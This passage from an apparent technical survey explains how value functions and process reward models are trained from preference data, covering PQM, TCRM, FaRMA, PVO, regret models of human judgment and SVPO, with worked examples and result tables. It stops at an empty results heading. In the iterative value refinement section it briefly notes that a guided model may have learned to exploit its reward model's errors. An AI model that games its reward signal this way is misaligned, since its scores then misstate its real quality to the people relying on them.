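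A plain difference of scores, without the logistic function, is less stable than either. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), an established robot-learning method, lowers the values of the policy's own actions relative to recorded ones, with equal pressure however wide the gap becomes. In a small two-dimensional example, Choi and Xu found that CQL's values and gradients were several orders of magnitude larger than those of other methods. RankQ uses the logistic loss, which it calls softplus, so its pressure fades once the order is right. Choi and Xu regard this as protection against synthetic rankings that happen to be wrong. Gentler pressure alone does not explain RankQ's results, because when they gave CQL the softplus form, its success at stacking cubes stayed near that of the pretrained robot model.

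### Restoring a common scale with regression

Adding a regression loss determines the overall level of the scores. Suppose training always prefers A to B and also penalises the squared distance of each score from its true success rate, which is 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B. With equal weights on the logistic loss and the two squared errors, the best scores are 0.95 for A and 0.15 for B. Their average matches the true average of 0.55 because the ranking loss does not affect it, but the ranking loss widens the gap from 0.5 to 0.81. With ten times the weight on regression, the scores are 0.82 and 0.28.

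RankQ takes its regression targets from temporal-difference learning, which fits each value to the immediate reward plus the critic's own estimate of later reward. This links the values of successive states, which pairwise comparisons do not do.

Preference data often contain no numerical reward to regress on, so *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) uses the reward model's own score for the finished answer as the target. The method, TCRM, applies the logistic loss to complete answers only. It adds a penalty on the squared distance between each earlier token's score and the final score, and another on the squared distance between neighbouring tokens' scores. In both, the later score is a fixed target, so training moves the earlier score towards it. The best earlier score is then the average final score over possible continuations. All scores within an answer share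 a scale, but each prompt still has one free offset.

Nikulkov tested whether models could pick the better of two answers from the first half of each. Ordinary reward models, trained on finished answers, were right 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that a ranking loss on complete texts teaches a model little about incomplete ones. TCRM's accuracy on the half answers ranged from 57.6% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 88.9% for a 32-billion-parameter one, and its accuracy on finished answers stayed within 0.6 points of the ordinary models'. However, the averaging property holds only approximately, and the errors are larger for short prefixes.

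### PQM: ranking the steps of one solution

Wendi Li and Yixuan Li introduced the Process Q-value Model (PQM) in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* to rank the steps along a single solution. They define a step's Q-value as the log-odds of reaching the right answer after it, which is the scale that single-rollout labels produce. On this scale A is 1.39 and B is −0.85. Their definition uses an ideal policy that nobody has, so they derive the order of its Q-values from an assumption about how it behaves.

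PQM's theorem assumes that when an ideal policy's work is correct so far, it is much more likely to write a correct next step than a wrong one. It also assumes that the policy is more likely to reach the right answer from correct work than from wrong work. Suppose the policy writes a correct next step nine times in ten, and succeeds 80% of the time after a correct step and 30% after a wrong one. Before the step, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. A correct step raises the chance by 5 percentage points, while a wrong step lowers it by 45. Similar averaging shows that further wrong steps lower it further. By the theorem, each correct step in a solution has a higher Q-value than the correct step before it, and each wrong step has a lower Q-value than the wrong step before it. The value of the question alone, $Q_0$, is slightly below that of the first correct step and far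 above that of the first wrong one. For a solution with three correct steps followed by two wrong ones, the order from lowest to highest is step 5, step 4, the question, step 1, step 2, step 3, with a wide gap between step 4 and the question.

The proof classifies partial solutions only as correct or wrong. But a correct step can still lead to a dead end, and the chance of success then falls, contrary to the theorem. To check the result empirically, Li and Li sampled 32 completions after each step of 256 solutions, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a strong model, as a stand-in for the ideal policy. Success rates after correct steps were generally above 50% and rose as the solution progressed. Those after wrong steps were generally below 15%, and mostly lower for later wrong steps.

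PQM's training loss is a modified Plackett-Luce loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|} \log \frac{e^{Q_{c_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t} e^{Q_{c_q}} + \sum_{w \in W} e^{Q_w+\zeta}}$$

Here $C$ and $W$ are the sets of correct and wrong steps, $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are the correct steps in order of appearance, and $c_0$ stands for the question. Each term of the loss compares one correct step with the earlier correct steps, the question and all the wrong steps. The margin $\zeta$ multiplies the weight of every wrong step by $e^{\zeta}$, or about 55 for $\zeta = 4$. With this margin, two correct steps with scores of 0.5 and 1 and one wrong step with a score of −2 give a loss of 2.74, which falls to 0.68 if the wrong step's score drops to −6. Swapping the scores of the two correct steps then adds only 0.16, so the loss mostly rewards separating correct steps from wrong ones.

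Li and Li set $Q_0$ to 0 to simplify the computation, which also fixes the offset. Zero log-odds means a 50% chance of success, so an easy question and a nearly impossible one get the same starting score. PQM's scores are therefore much better suited to comparing solutions to one question than to comparing progress on different questions.

The training labels come from Math-Shepherd, an existing dataset with automatic step labels. A step counts as correct if at least one of several rollouts from it reaches the right answer, and every step after the first wrong one counts as wrong. With eight rollouts, step B would be labelled correct 94% of the time. Because all steps after the first wrong one get the same label, the practical loss does not rank wrong steps against each other. Li and Li also tried a version that does, and it usually performed worse.

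They trained a value head on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek mathematics model and used it to choose among solutions that other models wrote. They scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The table gives the accuracy of the solution chosen from 128 candidates. The outcome model scores only the finished solution, and the squared-error and cross-entropy models predict each step's label, 0 or 1.

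| Test set, solution writer | Outcome model | Squared error | Cross-entropy | PQM, ζ = 2 | PQM, ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 38.2% | 38.4% | 42.0% | 41.2% | 44.6% |
| MATH500, MuggleMath-13B | 28.2% | 34.0% | 37.0% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| MATH500, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 43.2% | 38.0% | 39.8% | 51.4% | 47.8% |
| GSM-Plus, MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 58.3% | 58.2% | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.2% |
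| GSM-Plus, MuggleMath-13B | 54.5% | 59.1% | 62.2% | 65.6% | 65.5% |
| GSM-Plus, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 71.1% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 72.3% | 72.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 11.6 points comes from the third row, with $\zeta = 2$. The cross-entropy model was unusually weak there and scored lower with 128 candidates than with eight (43.6%). PQM led by 4.0 points with eight candidates. In the first two rows, PQM trails cross-entropy with $\zeta = 2$ and leads by 2.6 and 2.0 points with $\zeta = 4$. Two points on MATH500 are ten questions. PQM's advantage on GSM-Plus is more consistent.

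Much of the gain depends on the margin. In separate runs on slightly less data, PQM without a margin chose a correct solution 36.4%, 28.0% and 46.6% of the time on the three MATH500 sets. The first two figures are well below those for cross-entropy, so replacing classification with ranking was not enough by itself. A margin of 16 also did badly. With half the training set, both PQM and cross-entropy did worse than picking at random from the 128 solutions, and PQM was clearly better than cross-entropy only with three quarters of the data.

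PQM also helped to guide solutions as a model wrote them. In a search that kept eight partial solutions, a Llama model scored 31.6% on MATH500 with PQM and 26.4% with cross-entropy, while Eurus scored 29.2% with PQM and 24.2% with cross-entropy.

In one of Li and Li's examples, a solution to $x = \sqrt{11-2x}+4$, PQM's score falls from −0.07 to −5.4 at the first algebra mistake. Taken as log-odds, that is a drop from a 48% chance of success to 0.4%. The cross-entropy score falls only from 0.85 to 0.63, so PQM marks the mistake much more clearly. But the margin produces a wide gap between correct and wrong steps, so the 0.4% is probably not a good estimate of how often a model would recover.

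Later work still uses the loss and has examined its limitations. *FreePRM* (2025) objects that ranking Q-values depends on high-quality step labels, just as classification does. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) credits PQM with capturing how steps depend on one another. It also explains that rollout labels can be wrong in both directions, because a policy can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a correct one.

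*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) compared the losses on the same rollout labels. Switching from cross-entropy to PQM's loss raised the score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, from 27.7 to 37.9. It also raised the score on PRMBench, a broader test of step quality, from 38.8 to 45.4, but lowered the MATH500 score from 45.4 to 44.0. Keeping PQM's loss but replacing the rollout labels with labels from the paper's own method lowered the ProcessBench score slightly and raised the PRMBench score further, to 56.7, so the labels mattered at least as much as the loss on PRMBench.

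Locating a mistake also requires a cut-off between the scores of correct and wrong steps. A classifier has a natural cut-off at 50%, but PQM does not. For its ProcessBench comparison, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore used the PQM threshold that worked best on the benchmark's MATH portion.

### Values from log-probabilities and internal representations

Two other methods from 2024 learned values from preferences without training a value head on partial texts. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, trained a second language model $\pi_\theta$ and used its log-probability ratio to a reference model as the value:

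$$Q(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

Substituting this into the logistic loss gives DPO on single steps. A tree search supplies the pairs, each consisting of a step on the best path and its lowest-valued sibling. The second model only ranks five actions that the agent proposes, and the agent takes the top one.

The ratio removes the free offset without adding any information about the prefix. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, so $\pi_\theta$ can make one action more likely only by making others less likely, and this constraint is the same for a promising prefix as for a hopeless one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Zhai and colleagues use, the ideal gap of 2.23 between A and B would also require $\pi_\theta$ to favour A over B by a factor of about five billion, relative to the reference model. Training would normally stop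 far short of that, and the distorted probabilities do not spoil any text because the model is used only for ranking.

The 1.3-billion-parameter ranking model raised the average reward of a 3.8-billion-parameter agent from 0.30 to 0.61 on WebShop, a shopping simulation, and from 0.20 to 0.35 on HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark. It also raised GPT-4-turbo's average reward from 0.58 to 0.64 on WebShop and from 0.44 to 0.50 on HotPotQA. Each test had only 100 tasks. On WebShop, training on single steps gave a reward of 0.61, compared with 0.50 for training on whole attempts.

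ImplicitPRM, a later method, trains the same kind of ratio on whole answers and uses it to score partial answers. In Nikulkov's comparison, it was more accurate than TCRM on half-finished answers at some of the smaller model sizes, but less accurate at 14 and 32 billion parameters. Its accuracy on finished answers was 78% to 84%, compared with 84% to 94% for ordinary reward models.

Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, worked on the network's internal representations, the vectors it computes at each token. They kept the logistic ranking loss on whole answers and added a contrastive loss, which brings some pairs of vectors together and drives others apart. Written as a quantity to minimise, it is

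$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log\sigma\big(f(h_i^w, h_j^w)\big) - \log\big(1-\sigma(f(h_m^w, h_n^l))\big)$$

where $f$ is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. The vectors $h_i^w$ and $h_j^w$ come from an earlier and a later token of the preferred answer. The other two, $h_m^w$ and $h_n^l$, come from random tokens of the preferred and the dispreferred answer. After training, the value of a partial text is its similarity to the average representation of preferred answers. The limits on the cosine prevent these values from growing indefinitely, but nothing makes a value of zero correspond to a 50% chance of success.

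Zero still worked as a cut-off. Nath and colleagues generated 50 solutions per problem, discarded those with a negative value and took a vote among the rest. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 59.6% on MATH and from 84.8% to 86.0% on GSM8K. They calculate that stopping each solution at its first negative value would also save 55.6% of the tokens on MATH. The reward scores also separated right from wrong solutions better than before, and a policy trained with them gained an average of 1.7 points across seven mathematics benchmarks.

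TCRM later pursued the same aim of learning useful scores for partial answers from preferences between whole ones. It uses regression on the scores instead of a contrastive loss, so a partial answer's score estimates its final reward score rather than how closely it resembles earlier good answers.

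## Which policy the learned values describe

The value of a prefix depends on which policy completes it, but the ranking loss contains only two scores and a label and does not specify a policy. The kind of label therefore determines which policy the learned values describe.

### Three values for one prefix

Suppose step C in the counting problem lists all the qualifying numbers. The policy that generated the training data succeeds in 50% of its completions from C, because it makes mistakes in long lists, and in 30% from step B, which counts some numbers twice. Training then teaches the policy to check for double counting. It now succeeds from B 90% of the time, but it still makes mistakes in lists and succeeds from C only 60% of the time. The best possible policy always succeeds from both.

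| Policy that completes the text | Value of B | Value of C | Better step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy that generated the data | 0.3 | 0.5 | C |
| The policy now in training | 0.9 | 0.6 | B |
| The best possible policy | 1 | 1 | neither |

The tie in the last row is typical of tasks with a right answer. A text can nearly always continue with a correction, so almost every prefix has a best-possible value of 1, and these values don't help in choosing between steps. Best-possible values are more informative when quality is a matter of degree. For example, a summary that opens with a false claim may never become as good as one that opens with a true claim.

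Labels from rollouts describe the policy that ran the rollouts. Labels from tree search usually describe a somewhat better policy, because the search runs more simulations on branches that have done well. The right target depends on how the text will be finished. It is the policy's success rate if the policy will complete the text unaided. If a value function will also steer the later steps, the text should end better than the policy's average, and the values need to reflect that.

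### When the best answer starts with a low-scoring prefix

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, study this kind of steering. A base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays unchanged, and a value function adjusts its choice of each token $y_i$ after the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens:

$$\text{score}(y_i) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{1:i-1}) + \beta\, V(y_{1:i} \mid x)$$

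Here $\beta$ is the guidance weight. They show that two established ways of training $V$ can give a low score to a prefix of the best answer.

PARGS, an earlier method from the same group, applies the logistic loss to truncated answers that keep the label of the whole ones. Suppose that the dataset has four answers to one prompt. The best answer and two poor ones start with prefix P. A decent answer starts with prefix Q, which differs from P only in its last token. Raters compared the decent answer with each of the others, and they correctly preferred the best answer to it and preferred it to both poor ones. After truncation, P has beaten Q once and lost twice. The logistic loss fits the gap to the log-odds of the label, so

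$$V(P) - V(Q) = \log\frac{1/3}{2/3} \approx -0.69$$

Q gets the higher score even though the best answer starts with P. If the dataset contained the first comparison three times, P would win three of the five comparisons and the order would reverse, although nobody's preferences had changed. The values PARGS learns therefore depend on which answers are in the dataset and how often raters compared them.

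Controlled decoding, a method by Mudgal and colleagues, instead samples completions from the base model, scores them with a reward model and fits $V$ to the scores by squared error. Let the best answer have a reward of 6, the decent one 4 and a poor one −6. If the base model writes the best and the poor ending equally often after P, and always writes the decent ending after Q, then

$$V(P) = 0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-6) = 0, \qquad V(Q) = 4$$

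Whether P or Q is the better choice depends on the policy that finishes the text. Q is better if the base model finishes it alone, and P is better only if the policy chooses the good ending more than five times in six. Rashid and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding, as a general rule, that a value function should not depend on the model it is meant to improve.

Their objection is stronger when the value function also guides later tokens. Suppose the two endings after P diverge at the next token and $V$ correctly scores them 6 and −6. With $\beta = 0.5$, the guided model produces the good ending 99.8% of the time, which makes P worth about 5.97. Controlled decoding still gives P a value of 0 because it predicts what the unguided model would write.

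Rashid and colleagues propose a method called FaRMA, which alternates between two losses. One is the logistic loss on complete answers. The other requires each prefix to score as high as its best one-token extension:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\max} = \frac{1}{2}\Big[V(y_{1:i} \mid x) - \max_{y_{i+1}} V(y_{1:i+1} \mid x)\Big]^2$$

Applying this token by token passes the score of the best complete answer back to every prefix of it, so P gets 6 and Q gets 4. It also links scores at different depths of an answer, which comparisons between siblings do not. An ordinary value head would have to run once for every token in the vocabulary to find the maximum, but FaRMA's network scores every possible next token in one run.

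The theorem guarantees that every prefix of the answer with the highest learned reward scores at least as high as any other prefix. It assumes infinite training data and a network flexible enough to fit both losses exactly. Real datasets contain only a few of the possible continuations, so the network has to estimate the scores of the rest, and taking the maximum tends to select overestimates.

The usual goal of maximising reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model leads to a value between controlled decoding's average and FaRMA's maximum. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the value of a prefix under the best policy for that goal is

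$$V_\lambda(s) = \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\lambda} \mid s\big]$$

The value of P is 5.31 when $\lambda = 1$ and 1.70 when $\lambda = 10$. P has a higher value than Q when $\lambda$ is below about 3. The value depends on the base model because a policy that is penalized for every departure from that model cannot always choose the best ending.

Rashid and colleagues tested FaRMA with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 summaries of Reddit posts and with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on 50 dialogues. They evaluated the results with a separate reward model. In the table, ARGS scores prefixes with an ordinary reward model designed for whole answers, and CARDS resamples passages until they reach a reward threshold. DPO and the standard reinforcement learning algorithm PPO train the language model itself.

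| Method | Summaries: reward | Summaries: minutes | Dialogue: reward | Dialogue: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
| DPO | 2.08 | 2 | 1.73 | 2 |
| PPO | 2.05 | 2 | 1.92 | 2 |

FaRMA is clearly faster than the other guided methods, using about 107 model calls per summary against 642 for PARGS and 663 for controlled decoding. The rewards are less conclusive, with standard errors between 0.12 and 0.22. FaRMA's lead over controlled decoding on summaries is large, but its lead over PARGS in dialogue is only about one standard error. CARDS also reached 2.60 on summaries with a stricter threshold, though this took 78 minutes. These methods differ in architecture and training data as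 well as in their losses, so the results don't show how much of FaRMA's gain comes from the maximum.

### PVO: values that imply the right rewards

Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, also aim at the values of the best policy, but they work on robot control, where rewards can arrive at every step. Their data are recorded trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and preferences between pairs of them. The method, PVO, starts from the Bellman equation, by which the Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. Turned around, the equation lets any candidate Q-function $f$ imply a reward for every step:

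$$r_f(s,a) = f(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} f(s',a')\Big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. If $f$ gives an action a value of 5 and the best action after it a value of 3, the first action must have earned 2. The maximum makes $f$ describe the best policy. For text with a single reward at the end, every earlier token should have an implied reward of zero, and this is exactly FaRMA's constraint.

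PVO first trains a reward model $\hat r$ on the preferences with the logistic loss. Preferences between trajectories reveal how their total rewards differ, but say little about how each total divides into steps. Temporal-difference learning would nevertheless fit every value to the reward model's estimate for that particular step. PVO's value alignment loss uses only the totals of two trajectories, $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$:

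$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VA}} = \Big(\big[r_f(\tau_0) - r_f(\tau_1)\big] - \big[\hat r(\tau_0) - \hat r(\tau_1)\big]\Big)^2$$

If the reward model gives the trajectories totals of 5 and 3, and the rewards implied by $f$ add up to 4 and 3.5, the loss is $(0.5 - 2)^2 = 2.25$. Implied totals of 12 and 10 would give a loss of zero, because the loss depends only on the difference between the totals. PVO uses ranking to train the reward model and regression on differences to train the value function. The regression needs no preference labels of its own, so it can use every recorded trajectory.

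Kang and Oh prove that, to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's expected reward with high probability, PVO needs numbers of preferences and trajectory pairs that both grow as

$$O\!\left(\frac{C^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

if everything else stays fixed. Halving the shortfall thus takes four times as much data. For APPO, their own earlier method, the bound on the number of trajectories grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the shortfall takes sixteen times as many.

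The quantity $C$ measures how much larger the errors in $f$'s implied rewards can be on the trajectories of a new policy than on the recorded ones. If the recordings leave out some kind of behaviour, $C$ can be so large that the guarantee is useless. PVO's theorem requires good coverage for every policy that the value function could produce, whereas APPO's requires it only for the best policy. PVO's theorem also assumes that the models can represent the true rewards, the true dynamics and the Q-functions of all policies.

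The practical version of PVO replaces the maximum with an expectile, a kind of average that gives extra weight to high values. Kang and Oh give Q-values above the estimate a weight of 0.7 and those below it 0.3. For two equally common actions worth 6 and −6, like the two endings of P, the expectile is 2.4, while the average is 0 and the maximum is 6. The learned values therefore describe a policy somewhere between the one that generated the data and the best possible one.

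The main tests cover eight simulated robot-arm tasks, with 500 or 1,000 preferences that a program generated from the true rewards. On data from partly trained robots, PVO succeeded 67.6% of the time on average, against 56.3% for IQL and 55.0% for APPO. On a mixture of expert and random behaviour, PVO averaged 70.5%, IQL 62.8% and APPO 24.2%. IQL is the most informative comparison because it uses the same networks and settings as PVO but fits values by temporal-difference learning. PVO's advantage varied greatly between tasks. With 500 preferences on the mixed data, it raised success at turning a dial from 13.6% to 73.4%, while IQL was slightly better at sweeping an object on both kinds of data.

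Replacing temporal-difference learning with the value alignment loss also improved two other algorithms. Kang and Oh hypothesize that the loss spreads the reward model's errors over a whole trajectory, whereas temporal-difference learning can amplify them from step to step. The experiments include no text or human preferences.

### What people judge when they compare segments

PVO treats a preference as evidence about the rewards collected along each trajectory. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, dispute this for segments, meaning short pieces of behaviour cut from longer ones. They propose that people prefer the segment with less regret, where regret measures how far each action falls short of the best one:

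$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Each term is the negative of an action's advantage under the optimal policy. When transitions are deterministic, the terms sum to the optimal value at the start of the segment minus both the rewards collected and the optimal value at its end.

Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its destination and each move has a reward of −1. In one segment the van makes two moves towards the destination, and in another it makes two moves away. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so a judge who looks only at rewards has no preference. The first segment has a regret of 0 because the van is on the shortest route. The second has a regret of 4 because the van has made two moves and is now seven moves away, for a total of nine instead of five. If the probability of a preference is the logistic function of the regret gap, the judge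 prefers the first segment 98% of the time.

The two models rank complete answers to the same prompt the same way. Both answers start from the same value and nothing follows either, so the one with the higher reward also has less regret. The models differ on unfinished text. Neither step A nor step B has earned any reward yet, so a rater who counted only rewards would be indifferent between them. Regret has a similar problem if taken literally, because the best possible policy would recover from B. A rater who prefers A must have a less capable writer in mind. Human comparisons of steps therefore describe the policy the rater imagines, which may recover from mistakes much more or less often than the policy in training.

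If people do judge by regret, a score learned from their comparisons is closer to an advantage than to a reward. It is then enough to choose the step with the highest score, whereas choosing the step with the highest immediate reward would be short-sighted. But like any advantage, the score can't be used to judge whether a draft is worth continuing.

Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments determine which policies are best if the preferences are based on regret, but sometimes do not if they are based on collected rewards. Consider a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10, and a safe option worth 0. Someone who compares outcomes prefers the win to the safe option and the safe option to the loss. These preferences would be the same if the win were only 9, but the gamble would no longer be worth taking. If the person sometimes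 makes errors, the error rates can reveal how much the outcomes differ in value, much as noisy labels determine score gaps. Noise does not help when attempts can differ in length, because changing the reward per move from −1 to +1 does not affect any preference between segments of equal length, but makes the best policy avoid the destination forever.

To see which model fits real people better, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 online workers about a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The average logistic loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. At these losses, the models typically gave people's actual choices probabilities of about 57% and 54%, so neither predicted individual choices well. However, among pairs with the same difference in collected rewards, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the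 van's position more.

The team then learned rewards from the human preferences and computed the best policy for those rewards. With about 18 to 91 preferences per training set, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often. With 181 or more, both models always led to a near-optimal policy.

The evidence comes from a single small task. The workers learned the rewards beforehand as dollar amounts, and the team excluded those who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep. People who compare steps in a proof have no such training, and they may be unable to tell which step is best, although the regret model assumes they can.

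### Stale pairs and iterative value refinement

A change in the policy can make old pairs misleading. In the example at the start of this section, the old policy's rollouts rank C above B. After training, B is the better step, but the stored label still has C above B. A developer can check for this by running new rollouts on a sample of old pairs and counting how often the order changes. Close pairs also change order by chance, so the count is meaningful only when compared with the count from a second set of rollouts from the old policy. Some labels last longer than others because, for example, a step into which someone deliberately inserted a wrong number will probably remain worse than the original under almost any policy.

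Old pairs can also become irrelevant even though their labels are still correct. Once the policy stops generating steps like B, pairs that contain them are of little use, and the dataset may not include the policy's new mistakes.

*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for guided generation. The problem arises even though the language model never changes, because each new value function changes what the guided model writes. A value function trained only on the base model's answers is trained on few of the better answers that guidance is supposed to produce.

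Their method, iterative value refinement, first samples four answers per prompt from the base model. A reward model scores each answer, and the value function is trained with squared error to predict that final score from every prefix of the answer. The new value function then guides the base model in generating four more answers per prompt, which supply the training data for the next round. The standard version has two rounds. The method uses regression, but a developer could collect preference pairs in the same way, by sampling several continuations of each prefix from the current guided model. rStar-Math, a system for solving math problems, also repeats search and training in rounds.

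Liu and colleagues tested the values in a search that extends several partial answers one block of text at a time and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Two earlier methods, FUDGE and VAS, train value functions only on the base model's answers.

| Method | Summaries: reward | Dialogue: reward |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| VAS | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| Iterative refinement, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
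| Iterative refinement, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The second round raised the dialogue score by 0.3 but the summary score by only 0.05, and a third round raised the dialogue score only to 3.15. The same reward model supplied the training targets and the final scores, so the guided model may partly have learned to exploit the reward model's errors. As a separate check, GPT-4 compared dialogue answers and preferred the guided model's to the base model's 77.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for VAS and 72.5% for DPO. The team estimates that iterative refinement used eight times as much training compute per batch as VAS and half as much as DPO.

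Other results from the same paper suggest that learned values can help a policy they do not exactly describe. A value function trained on the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model raised that model's reward by 11.8 points. It also raised the reward of a 1-billion-parameter model by 11.5 points and that of an 8-billion-parameter model by 12.8.

On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the standard Llama 3 model responded safely 92.9% of the time without guidance. Guiding it with a value function trained on its own answers raised this to 96.1%, and using one trained on the answers of an "uncensored" version raised it to 97.5%. The two value functions differed by fewer than three of the 200 test prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that the uncensored model's answers were more varied. A model that nearly always refuses produces few harmful answers to learn from, so training data from the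 current policy alone may contain too few bad continuations.

The work grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, and the guided model can still choose only among continuations to which the base model already gives a fairly high probability. If the base model almost never generates the opening of the best answer, more rounds are unlikely to produce the data needed to estimate its value.

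## Training the policy and the value function with one loss

A developer can train the policy and the value function together on the same preference pairs by adding a value head to the policy, so that one language model outputs both token probabilities and a value score. For each pair, one part of the loss raises the probability of the preferred step relative to the dispreferred one, and another raises the preferred step's value score. Training the value function this way adds very little compute to training the policy alone. The labels can still become outdated, because the pairs come from an earlier version of the policy.

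The policy part of the loss depends only on the relative probability of the two steps. If training moves the better step from 50% to 40% and the worse step from 50% to 10%, the ratio between them rises from 1 to 4 and the loss falls, although the policy now takes the better step less often.

### SVPO

Chen and colleagues' Step-level Value Preference Optimization (SVPO) is an early detailed example of this approach. Its value head takes the network's representation at the last token of a step as input, and a tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1.

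The training data come from tree search. A model that has learned to imitate worked solutions proposes up to five next steps at each point, and the search follows the step with the largest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\bar\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $\bar\pi(a)$ is the average probability of the step's tokens, $N$ counts visits and $c$ is 1.25. The second term favours probable steps that the search has rarely tried. A right final answer counts 1, a wrong one −1, and a solution that is still unfinished after one further step counts 0. Each result $v$ then updates every step on its path by $Q \leftarrow Q + (v-Q)/N$, so $Q$ is a running average. On this scale, step A is worth 0.6 and step B −0.4.

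In each pair, the preferred step is the one with the highest Q-value among those from which the search reached a right answer. The dispreferred texts are random ones from which it never did: up to two siblings for each preferred step, one "cousin" (a step at the same depth with a different prefix), and one finished wrong solution of another length. Step B would therefore be dispreferred only if every completion the search tried from it failed, which happens 17% of the time with five completions.

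Before using the pairs, Chen and colleagues train the value head by regression, together with the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \mathbb{E}\big[(V(s) - \hat V(s))^2\big]$$

The target $\hat V$ is the final reward for a finished solution and the search's Q-value for an unfinished one. Write $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the two partial solutions, including their last steps. The preference stage compares a gap in the policy's implicit reward with a gap in the explicit value:

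$$\Delta_\pi = \beta\log\frac{\pi(s_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(s_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l)}, \qquad \Delta_V = V(s_w) - V(s_l)$$

For siblings, the shared prefix cancels in $\Delta_\pi$, leaving only the probabilities of the two steps. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SVPO}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta_\pi) + \max(0,\gamma-\Delta_V) + \big(\Delta_\pi - \text{sg}[\Delta_V]\big)^2$$

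The first term is DPO on single steps, and the second is a hinge loss with margin $\gamma$. The third moves the policy's gap towards the value head's gap, $\Delta_V$. The sg ("stop gradient") operator treats $\Delta_V$ as a constant during training, so this term does not move the value head towards the policy.

The tanh keeps $\Delta_V$ between −2 and 2. To match it, the policy must shift its preference between the two texts, relative to the reference model, by a factor between $e^{-2/\beta}$ and $e^{2/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this range is wide enough for the policy to match any value gap. For example, a gap of 0.5 corresponds to a factor of $e^5$, or about 148.

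In practice, Chen and colleagues keep the imitation and regression losses in this stage too, and give each term its own weight. The whole procedure is:

```
policy = model trained to imitate worked solutions
run tree search on the training questions; store Q-values and pairs
pretrain policy and value head: imitation + 0.01 * squared error
reference = frozen copy of policy

for each batch of pairs (s_w, s_l):
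    gap_pi = beta * (log-ratio of s_w - log-ratio of s_l)   # beta = 0.1
    gap_V  = V(s_w) - V(s_l)
    loss   = -log sigmoid(gap_pi)
             + 0.25  * max(0, 0.5 - gap_V)
             + 0.001 * (gap_pi - stop_gradient(gap_V))^2
             + 0.25  * squared error of V against search values
             + 5     * imitation loss
    update all weights
```

Suppose the policy equals the reference model and chooses A and B with equal probability, and the value head scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.1. This example omits the imitation and regression terms, treats scores and logits as free parameters, and uses a learning rate of 0.1. The policy term is 0.69, and one update raises A's probability from 50% to 50.25%. The hinge term is 0.4 before weighting, and the update moves the value scores of A and B to 0.225 and 0.075. The tying term is 0.01, and its gradient with respect to $\Delta_\pi$ has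 magnitude 0.0002, compared with 0.5 for the policy term.

With a weight of 0.001, the tying term is too weak to keep the policy on the value head's scale. If the value gap stays at 0.5, the tying term balances the opposing gradient on the policy only when $\Delta_\pi$ reaches about 4.75, nearly ten times the value gap. The weight of 5 on imitation overstates its relative strength, since developers usually average that loss over tokens while DPO sums log-probabilities. For a preferred text of 100 tokens, the imitation and DPO gradients on each token's log-probability are equal in size at the start of training.

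### Results and ablations

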